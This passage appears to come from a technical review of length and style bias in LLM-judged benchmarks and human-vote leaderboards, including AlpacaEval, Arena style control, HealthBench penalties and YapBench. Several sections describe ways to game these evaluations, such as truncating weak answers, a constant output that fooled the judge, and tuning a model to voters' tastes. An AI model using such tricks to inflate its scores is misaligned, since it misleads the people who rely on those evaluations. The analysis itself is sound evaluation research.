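The correction changed the leaderboard's order. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, saw its win rate rise from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and moved up 20 places. Mistral Large rose ten places and Claude 3 Opus five. Among the models near the top, preference-trained open models fell the most. One of them, a Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, averaged 2,616 characters per answer. Its win rate dropped from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent, and it fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias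 towards longer answers.

They also compared the new ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase is encouraging but small, and their test gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Arena votes are also affected by length bias, and LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, later began adjusting its ratings for length and formatting. The closer match to the Arena therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored longer answers more than voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected score is free of bias.

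### Ways to cheat the correction

A correction that helps short answers gives developers an incentive to shorten their bad ones. Suppose a developer cuts every weak answer down to a few characters and leaves intact only the strong answers that are about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever its answer is as long as the baseline's. The regression therefore attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

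Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. The damaged answers had a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent, which was about right for their quality. The simple regression raised it to 25.9 per cent.

The defence against this attack is regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ during fitting. When a model's losses could be due to either weakness or shortness, the penalty makes the regression attribute them to the model term first and only the remainder to the length term. This cut the truncated answers' score to 12.2 per cent and barely changed the scores of models whose answers were not manipulated. The truncated answers still scored more than three times their raw win rate, so the penalty reduces the gain from truncation but does not eliminate it.

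The regression also can't correct the scores of a judge that someone has deliberately fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program returning the same uninformative text for every instruction could reach a raw win rate of 76.9 per cent. Its length-controlled rate was even higher, at 86.5 per cent, because the text was short. The best verified entry on the leaderboard at the time had 57.5 per cent. A high AlpacaEval score therefore can't be trusted without at least a quick look at the answers behind it.

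### Simpler corrections

People had suggested other corrections before the regression, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them.

The length-balanced win rate splits the 805 comparisons into those where the tested model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter, then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. If a model wins 60 per cent of the comparisons where its answer was longer and 30 per cent of the others, it scores 45 per cent. The measure is easy to understand but unstable when one group is small. If a model's answers are longer in 795 of the 805 comparisons, the other ten determine half its score.

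The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length, which lowers the scores of models that write longer responses. Of the versions tested, the best used a logistic curve. The result is no longer the percentage of comparisons won, and swapping the two models may not give 100 minus the original score.

| Method | Points gained by truncating bad answers | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across concise, ordinary and verbose prompts |
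|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |

The length-balanced win rate is worse than the regression on every measure, and truncating responses makes it nearly useless. The length-normalised win rate does surprisingly well and is harder to game by truncation than the regression. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result can still be interpreted as a win rate.

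Another option is to discard pairs whose answers differ in length. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests how robust reward models are to rewording, did this in a side check that compared answers produced with the help of two reward models. It kept only pairs within three tokens of each other, which left 100 to 250 comparisons per setting. The preferred reward model won 58, 57 and 52 per cent of them. The sampling error is 3 to 5 points, so the last figure cannot be distinguished from a tie. Strict matching requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it discards a lot of data. The remaining pairs may also be unusual, since answers tend to match in length when the request leaves little choice in how to answer.

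### Matching the reference answer

Hu and colleagues avoid that loss of data by changing the baseline. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers for each instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. It compares each test answer with the reference from the same band, so a 350-word answer is compared with the 200–400-word reference. The score is a plain win rate and needs no regression.

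They argue that adjusting for length after the vote is unreliable because length affects what people prefer. To show this, they compared both methods with human choices, using GPT-4 answers written under three prompts. The third prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Prompt | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled rate | People, matched reference | GPT-4 judge, matched reference |
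|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the second column with the first and find that the length-controlled rate differs from human preferences by 7 to 24 points. The win rates from AdapAlpaca's judge are within about a point of those from people who saw the same matched pairs.

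That comparison is a poor test of the regression. The first column shows the choices of people who saw a short answer next to a long one and could prefer the long one. The length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal, so it should differ from those choices. The third column is a better target because it shows people's choices between answers of similar length. Against that column, the errors fall to 5.6 points for concise answers and 1.9 for detailed ones.

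With the third prompt, people preferred the answers 58.9 per cent of the time even when the reference was about as long, but the regression put them at 49.4 per cent, slightly below GPT-4's ordinary answers. The correction seems to have removed about nine points that people would have awarded at equal length. This is only one prompt and one model, but we should expect this kind of error if longer answers are sometimes longer because they are better.

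AdapAlpaca's bands are 200 words wide, so a 210-word answer can still be compared with a 390-word one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length can change its quality, so a reference that GPT-4 stretched to 900 words may be easier to beat than the one it wrote in 300. Matching lengths also does nothing to discourage verbosity. A model that answers a yes-or-no question in 900 words is compared with a 900-word reference, and it scores 50 per cent if the two are equally bloated.

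### When a longer answer says more

The regression assumes that the choice of model affects the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of the answer, and indirectly, through its length. Statisticians call length a mediator in this causal chain, and setting the length term to zero is meant to leave only the direct effect. Removing the indirect effect makes sense if the judge prefers long texts just for being long.

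Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap from dripping. The baseline lists four likely causes, and the tested model lists six, all correct and relevant. The two extra causes make the second answer longer, and they are also why the judge prefers it. If this happens on many instructions, the model's longest answers are also its most complete and win most often. The regression will estimate a large φ and remove those wins from the model's score. It has no variable for content, so it can't distinguish a preference for more words from a preference for more causes. If judges respond mainly to information, and longer answers win because they contain more of it, as Hu and colleagues believe, this would happen all the time.

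Experiments on people show how hard it is to separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had human graders compare outputs built to differ in quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. The study then reworked some pairs to make the better output the shorter one, and the better output's win rate in those pairs fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

The average of those two figures, 57 per cent, estimates the win rate with length balanced. By that estimate, about a third of the original 20-point advantage was unrelated to length. But *JudgmentBench* warns against calling the other two thirds bias, because the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting them to a word count may have damaged them in other ways. The length-controlled win rate is similarly ambiguous, though it uses only the original answers.

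The regression's defenders can reply that it is reasonable to compare models at equal length. A reader with two minutes to spare wants to know which model gives the better 300-word answer, and a model that wins only by writing 600 words hasn't shown that it can give one. Dubois and colleagues list among their limitations the simplifying assumption that users want an equal-length comparison. They also say they tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, with one judge prompt, and that it does not solve the other problems of LLM judges.

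The assumption suits requests for advice or an explanation better than requests for everything, such as a complete list of side effects. The length-controlled rate measures how good the answers would be at the baseline's length, which is not relevant when the user wants a complete list. It is also a poor guide to whether a model writes too much, since it ignores how long the answers really are.

### Models that are always longer

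The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval never checks this. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, there is no evidence of what its answers would be like at the baseline's length. In the formula, tanh(d / s) is then close to 1 for every instruction, so the length term is nearly constant and can't be separated from the model term. The regularisation shifts the effect of length into the model term, where it counts as quality.

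The same work found a suspiciously high length-controlled win rate for Llama 3 8B after one training method made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. The model's results on another benchmark suggested a much lower rate. The work proposes prompting such models for some shorter and longer answers, so that the regression has answers of different lengths to compare.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained a small Mistral model with repeated rounds of preference training and compared it with GPT-4o, which also served as the judge. The average answer grew more than fivefold, from 1,375 characters to 7,506. The raw win rate rose from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent and the length-controlled one from 6.8 to 18.4, so the correction lowered the final win rate by only a tenth of a point. They say they have not validated the adjustment for answers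 this long.

The correction can even favour the wordier model. Tsai and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with sample answers from GPT-4o among its training candidates and one without. Against the June 2023 GPT-4, they scored as follows:

| Version | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o answers | 5,324 | 64.2% | 69.5% |
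| Without | 2,648 | 66.2% | 55.4% |

The version with answers twice as long was two points behind before the correction and 14 ahead after it. If the correction raises the score of a model with longer answers, φ is negative, which means that the model tended to do worse where it wrote more. Runaway text is one possible cause. In a similar run, about 5 per cent of answers reached or nearly reached the maximum length, and some broke off unfinished. If answers like these lose, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would have done better with shorter answers. That prediction may be correct, but the corrected score then discounts a fault in the answers that the user actually received.

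### Use in 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard's last published update is from December 2024, and it includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. A user comment under OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* reports that the company shut off access to the original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on 26 March 2026. New entries therefore can't be scored with the original judge.

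Researchers who develop preference training still use length-controlled win rates heavily. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) treat them as the primary score on AlpacaEval, because this kind of training tends to lengthen answers. The choice between raw and length-controlled win rates can change which method looks better. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its own method trails ordinary DPO on raw win rate, at 44.8 per cent to 47.5, but leads once length is controlled, at 49.0 to 48.2.

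A lead of 0.8 points is too small to mean much, because with 805 instructions the sampling error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 1.8 points. AlpacaEval's software reports a smaller error for the length-controlled rate, at most 0.26 points in the runs of Tsai and colleagues. They explain that it measures only how well the regression fits and should not be used to compare models.

Many recent scores also come from a different judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1, and Tsai and colleagues replaced both the judge and the baseline. Scores from such variants aren't comparable with the old leaderboard, and nobody has shown that the 0.98 correlation with human votes applies to them. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested AlpacaEval's judging prompt with a newer, small OpenAI model on 100 Arena instructions. The resulting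 rankings of 20 strong models correlated with human rankings at 0.73 (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 0.91). This test used no length correction, and strong models of similar quality are harder to rank than the mixed group of 2024. Still, the 0.98 correlation is weak evidence of how well a current judge would rank current models.

Length control also doesn't fix unstable verdicts, because it adjusts the overall win rate and leaves individual verdicts unchanged. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge ten times on identical AlpacaEval answers and found that 5.3 per cent of verdicts flipped between runs. Ayyagari also checked 15 cases, drawn from several benchmarks, in which one model was expected to rank above another. Adjusting for length mattered in only two of them, and in one of those the result depended on which of two adjustments was used.

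A more serious concern is that gains on AlpacaEval may not carry over to other tests. *LSC-DPO* tested a set of publicly released models from an earlier study, all trained from the same starting model with different preference methods. It used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All of the models scored below the starting model, although they had beaten it on AlpacaEval. *LSC-DPO* still kept AlpacaEval as one of its two main tests.

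The regression has outlasted the benchmark. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to evaluate personalised answers, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied it to translations. The translation study found that the length-controlled and raw win rates agreed to within one or two points, and estimated that the method needs about 400 items per comparison. A translation must keep the original's meaning, so its length can vary less than that of a chatbot's answer. The second version of Arena-Hard includes a length adjustment, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used to check that a model trained for shorter answers had not lost quality.

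## Style control in leaderboards built on human votes

People who vote on chatbots also tend to pick the longer answer. The best-known site that collects such votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and learn which is which only after voting. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline on the same instructions, but Arena's questions and opponents change from vote to vote. A plain win rate would therefore overstate the quality of a model that faced weak opponents.

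### From votes to ratings

Arena gets round this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each chatbot a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = logistic(βA − βB)

Software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A model that wins half its votes against strong opponents therefore ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents. Reward models use the same formula, but with scores for single answers instead of strengths for whole models.

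To get a rating, Arena multiplies β by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds an arbitrary constant, so only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 means 76 per cent. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

The ratings also have margins of error, and models whose margins overlap can share a rank. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the fit has given less weight to battles that appear often, so old models with many votes don't dominate the result.

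### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 the site's operators tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms compare the two answers on length in tokens and on the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each starts as

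(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and is then rescaled so that the four coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, but style control uses the same γ values for all models. The regression can therefore adjust the score of a model that always writes long answers, because it estimates the effect of length from all models' battles. But it assumes that voters reward length equally regardless of the model or the question.

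LMSYS fitted the coefficients three ways:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length difference of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's chance of winning an even match from 50 to 56 per cent, which is equivalent to about 43 rating points. The same difference in lists raises the chance to only 50.8 per cent. When length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because long answers tend to contain more lists and some of the effect of length is then attributed to lists.

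The adjustment moved several well-known models on the overall leaderboard:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the leaderboard controlled for length and eight when it controlled for formatting, even though the length coefficient is much larger. The coefficient measures how strongly votes vary with a feature, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its opponents'. Opus apparently lost more from its plain formatting than from its length.

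### One pair before and after

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of regression on a smaller site. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own chatbot built from that base. The best of the ten came from an agent running on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Rating without style control | Rating with style control |
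|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,182 | 1,094 |
| Model trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 |

Before the adjustment, NVIDIA Instruct led the other model by 21 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53 per cent. Afterwards the two were level, so differences in length and formatting were enough to account for NVIDIA's lead. Both ratings fell because the adjustment narrowed the spread of ratings around a fixed average of 1,000.

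But people still preferred NVIDIA's answers. In a second round, after further training, the adjusted ratings were again about level, at 1,054 for NVIDIA Instruct and 1,061 for its rival. The researchers then set up 65 extra battles between the two, of which NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and lost 18. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 66 per cent, close to the 63 per cent implied by the unadjusted ratings of 1,134 and 1,041. This isn't an independent test, because some of these battles went into the ratings. Still, the unadjusted rating is the better guide to which model people will choose, while the adjusted one estimates what they would choose if the answers matched in style.

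### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison kept a copy of the announcement, which credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a score of 1,417 on LMArena. That was second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta openly labelled the entry as experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. They soon noticed that the downloadable version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

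LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Llama 4 model's battles, with the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. With style control on, the model dropped from second place to fifth, at 1,307 points. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

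Style control thus moved the experimental model down three places, while the released model was 30 places lower. The ranks may come from different versions of the list, and The Decoder notes that many models were only a few points apart. Even so, counts of tokens, headers, lists and bold text seem to capture only a small part of what made the experimental version popular. Arena later tried adding the number of emoji and an LLM's rating of each answer's tone to the controls. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Controlling for these features as well as style lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

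The rules at the time did not expressly forbid customised versions, as heise online notes in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta said it had experimented with many versions and optimised this one for chat. It denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. LMArena replied that it had expected developers to read its policy differently, and that Meta should have said more clearly that it had tailored this model to voters' tastes (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena promised to update its rules.

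The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let a developer list a model shortly before release only after confirming in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Developers may still test several anonymous variants privately before releasing one. The Decoder reports that when critics objected to this practice, the operators replied that it is a good thing if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. On that view, tuning a chatbot to win votes is acceptable, and Meta's fault was the mismatch between the two models.

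### How Arena treats style now

Style control began as an option and, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues, has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. On 26 August 2025, however, Arena returned its leaderboard for models that search the web to standard Bradley–Terry ratings, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

Arena has since added terms to the regression that have nothing to do with style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary conversation with one model. In these battles voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added a term for each effect. A newer leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, relies on signs such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval as well as votes.

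A reader could easily miss all this. The help page that Arena (2026) updated in March explains ranks, scores and margins of error but doesn't mention style.

### Length still predicts votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that asks people to compare two answers during their own chats. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

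Raw figures like these exaggerate the effect of length, because strong models tend to write more than weak ones. Liu (2026) analysed 98,000 usable votes from Arena and found that word count predicted the winner best among 11 simple features of the text, but its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between models with similar win rates. A Bradley–Terry regression with style terms is less prone to this error because it estimates each model's strength together with the effects of style.

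In the latest data, from the second half of 2026, *RSI Arena* found that the longer answer won 72 per cent of decisive votes. The share rose from 57 per cent when the answers were within about a fifth of each other in length to 81 per cent when one was more than 6.7 times as long. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, compared with Arena's 0.249. The first-round estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, so a few hundred votes are not enough to estimate the coefficient precisely.

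*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used a far larger sample of 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a regression that included model strength, formatting and several measures of language, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3 per cent, and one of extra bold text raised them by 11 per cent. Either effect would raise an even chance of winning to 52 or 53 per cent, which is a small change for a single vote but can matter a great deal in a crowded ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on style control on the live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th.

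### Do voters really want longer answers?

There is a good case that voters' preference for longer answers reflects what they find useful. Arena voters usually wrote the question themselves, so they know best what they wanted from the answer. Their preference for length also varies with the request. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, the length coefficient was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for factual lookups.

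The benefit of extra length also shrinks as answers grow. In the French data, one extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 per cent among answers below the median length and by 6.3 per cent among those above it. We would expect this if people mainly dislike answers that leave something out. The lowest-rated model in the first round of *RSI Arena* gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens. A fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, and many of those were probably worse than the answers they were compared with.

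Huang and colleagues counted a vote in *RSI Arena* only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and voters nearly always spotted the off-topic answers planted to test their attention. The longer answer still won most of the time, so haste doesn't fully explain why voters prefer longer answers.

However, voters who have time to read an answer may not check it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and LLM graders deliberately flawed answers, and the graders rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In medicine, where voters' mistakes could do harm, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers were systematically longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. Length may also affect how often people catch errors. In an experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people correctly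 rejected a wrong answer 54 per cent of the time when it was of medium length, 31 per cent when it was long and 25 per cent when it was short.

Votes can also depend on things other than an answer's content. Scale AI's users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after the regression controlled for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but an unmeasured difference between the models could also explain the preference. Bold text may also win votes for reasons unrelated to content. In the formatting regression on the French votes, its effect was 30 per cent in conversations with one question and 7 per cent in longer ones. People who engage more with a chatbot may be less impressed by bold type, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The effect of length was nearly the same in both groups,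 which makes length look slightly less suspect than bold text.

On balance, the preference for full answers over skimpy ones seems real, but votes are poor evidence that more text improves an answer that is already several hundred tokens long.

### What the adjustment leaves open

The coefficients come from answers that models happened to write, so the regression, like AlpacaEval's, can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the useful content that came with it. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, but its 2025 work on emoji and tone was still observational.

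Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings a ranking closer to capability by comparing their French rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, across the 38 models that appeared in both. The correlation was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and 0.64 after controlling for formatting, length and language. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation on all seven capability measures they tried, but the margin of error for each drop included zero. The index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the comparison doesn't cover the two largest moves on the live leaderboard.

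The size of the adjustment also depends on which features the regression includes. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when the French regression controlled for formatting and 48 when it controlled for all of them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, which seems right as long as nobody knows how much of the difference is bias.

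An experiment could show the same content in different styles to randomly chosen voters and measure how much presentation alone changes their choices. The leaderboard's operator would still have to decide whether to adjust the ranking for that effect. If people prefer a version with headings because the headings help them find what they need, it isn't obvious that the operator should remove that advantage.

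## Measuring excess length directly

All the corrections so far start from a preference, either a vote or a judge's verdict, and estimate how much of it was due to length. Another approach is to penalize any text beyond what the answer needed. This avoids the regressions but requires someone to decide how much text was needed.

Rubrics are the obvious place to try measuring excess length directly, because they seldom deduct points for extra text. Suppose an extra sentence has a one in ten chance of earning 5 points and a one in a hundred chance of losing 5. It adds 0.45 points on average, so a developer who cares only about the score should want the model to keep adding sentences. The gain per sentence shrinks as fewer criteria remain unmet, but it rarely turns negative.

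### An allowance for each fact

Researchers who tested question-answering systems faced the same problem two decades ago. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" with fragments of news articles. For each question, a human assessor listed the facts, called nuggets, that a definition might contain and marked some as vital. Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that an answer contained. A system scored on recall alone could get full marks on every question by returning the whole collection of articles.

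Recall is usually balanced against precision, which here is the share of the facts in an answer that belong there. To calculate it, the assessors would have had to count every fact in each answer, including the useless ones, which they had found unworkable in an earlier trial. Voorhees illustrates the difficulty by asking how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

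Voorhees used length as a crude substitute. Each nugget in the answer, vital or not, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the answer fits within its total allowance. If the answer is longer,

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

One system's answer about Reeve contained three nuggets, which gave it an allowance of 300 characters. If that answer had been 600 characters long, it would have exceeded the allowance by 300, and its precision would have been 1 − 300/600 = 0.5. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives the same rule for TREC, NIST's much larger public competition.

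The formula simplifies to allowance divided by length. When the length exceeds the allowance, precision is therefore the number of matched facts per 100 characters, an early measure of information density. It counts only facts that the assessor wanted, and it can't exceed 1, so using fewer than 100 characters per fact doesn't raise precision further.

TREC combined precision P and recall R into one score:

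F = 10PR / (9P + R)

This treats recall as three times as important as precision. The Reeve answer contained two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. At 600 characters, it would score 0.65. Cutting it to 300 characters would raise the score only to 0.69, while adding the missing vital nugget and keeping it at 600 characters would raise the score to 0.95. A system could therefore gain far more by finding another vital nugget than by removing padding.

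The ranking of systems depends on how much weight recall gets, which is a subjective choice. The pilot treated recall as five times as important as precision, a figure Voorhees calls arbitrary. With that weight, a terse system whose answers averaged 165 characters came fourth of eight, and one that averaged 1,237 came sixth. With less weight on recall, the terse system came first and the other came last.

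The assessors' judgements also varied a little. In 2004, some teams submitted the same answers twice under different labels. Voorhees found that assessors scored identical answers differently on up to 12 of the 64 questions, but the average scores differed by at most 0.012.

### A price per character on HealthBench

OpenAI now charges for length on HealthBench, the rubric-based test of medical chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that developers could otherwise use length to raise a score without making the model safer or more useful. It therefore reports adjusted scores:

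adjusted score = raw score − p × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is measured in characters. The penalty p is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its Hard version and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which tests help for clinicians. It is only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where the models already score around 95 and have little room to improve. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters earn a bonus at the same rate.

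The table gives HealthBench results for OpenAI's models in order of raw score. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the same rule and repeats the earlier figures for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
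| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

The raw ranking is almost the same as a ranking by length. Taken at face value, the raw scores would mean OpenAI's models had become worse at medical conversation between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The adjustment moves Astra from fifth to first and GPT-5.1 from first to last. On HealthBench Professional, it doesn't change the order of the models in either card. OpenAI considers Professional the more informative test and believes HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. Astra's 0.6-point lead over GPT-5 on HealthBench therefore means little.

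OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. This is better than relying on the lengths models happen to write, as AlpacaEval and Arena do, because the same model produces both the short and the long answers, so a difference in ability between models can't be mistaken for an effect of length. But a model set to write more will usually add some useful medical content along with the padding, and the fitted line penalizes both. The line is also based only on OpenAI's models, so it may be wrong for another company's.

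GPT-5.1 comes closest in these figures to showing length inflating a rubric score. Its answers were 45 per cent longer than GPT-5's, and its raw score was 1.1 points higher, which would have looked like progress. However, the fitted line predicts a gain of 7.9 points for that much extra text. GPT-5.1's answers may have been worse in other ways, or text beyond about 3,000 characters may add less to the score than the line assumes. If so, the penalty is too harsh at that length and exaggerates GPT-5.1's fall in adjusted score. The results do not show that OpenAI lengthened the answers to score higher.

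For short answers, the linear adjustment can reward a model for leaving things out. If the rule applied all the way down, a blank answer would receive a bonus of 12 points on HealthBench and nearly 16 on the Hard version, where Astra's adjusted score is 36.6. No serious model would win with blank answers, but a developer could gain a net point on HealthBench by cutting 500 characters of advice that had earned two points. OpenAI leaves the details of the penalty out of the prompts, so models can't adjust their answers to it during the test, but a developer who has read the rule could still train a model to write less.

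The 2,000-character threshold is also the same for every case, even though someone who asks whether to call an ambulance needs much less text than someone who wants to understand a new diabetes diagnosis.

### A baseline for each question

YapBench, the benchmark that Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026, sets a separate target for each question. Its 304 prompts fall into three groups:

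- 60 are too unclear to answer, such as "help", a lone emoji or a row of dots.
- 126 are factual questions with one short answer.
- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command.

For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal answer, which was usually a brief request for clarification if the prompt was unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum. A model's score on a prompt is

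excess = max(0, length of its answer − length of the minimal answer)

The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. If a model replies "George Orwell wrote the book 1984.", it uses 34 characters, so the excess is 21. Subtraction works better here than division, because a few prompts with very short answers would dominate an average of ratios. The Orwell reply is 2.6 times as long as the minimal answer, but adding the same 21 characters to a two-character answer such as "12" would make it 11.5 times as long.

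To get a model's overall index, Borisov and colleagues take the median excess in each group and average the three medians. For GLM-4.7, the medians were 138.5 characters on unclear prompts, 58.5 on factual questions and 2 on code, which gives an index of 66.3. The average hides the difference between the model's nearly perfect brevity on one-line coding tasks and its rather wordy replies to unclear prompts. The index also has a margin of error of about 41 characters either way, which makes GLM-4.7's fourth place among the 76 models very uncertain.

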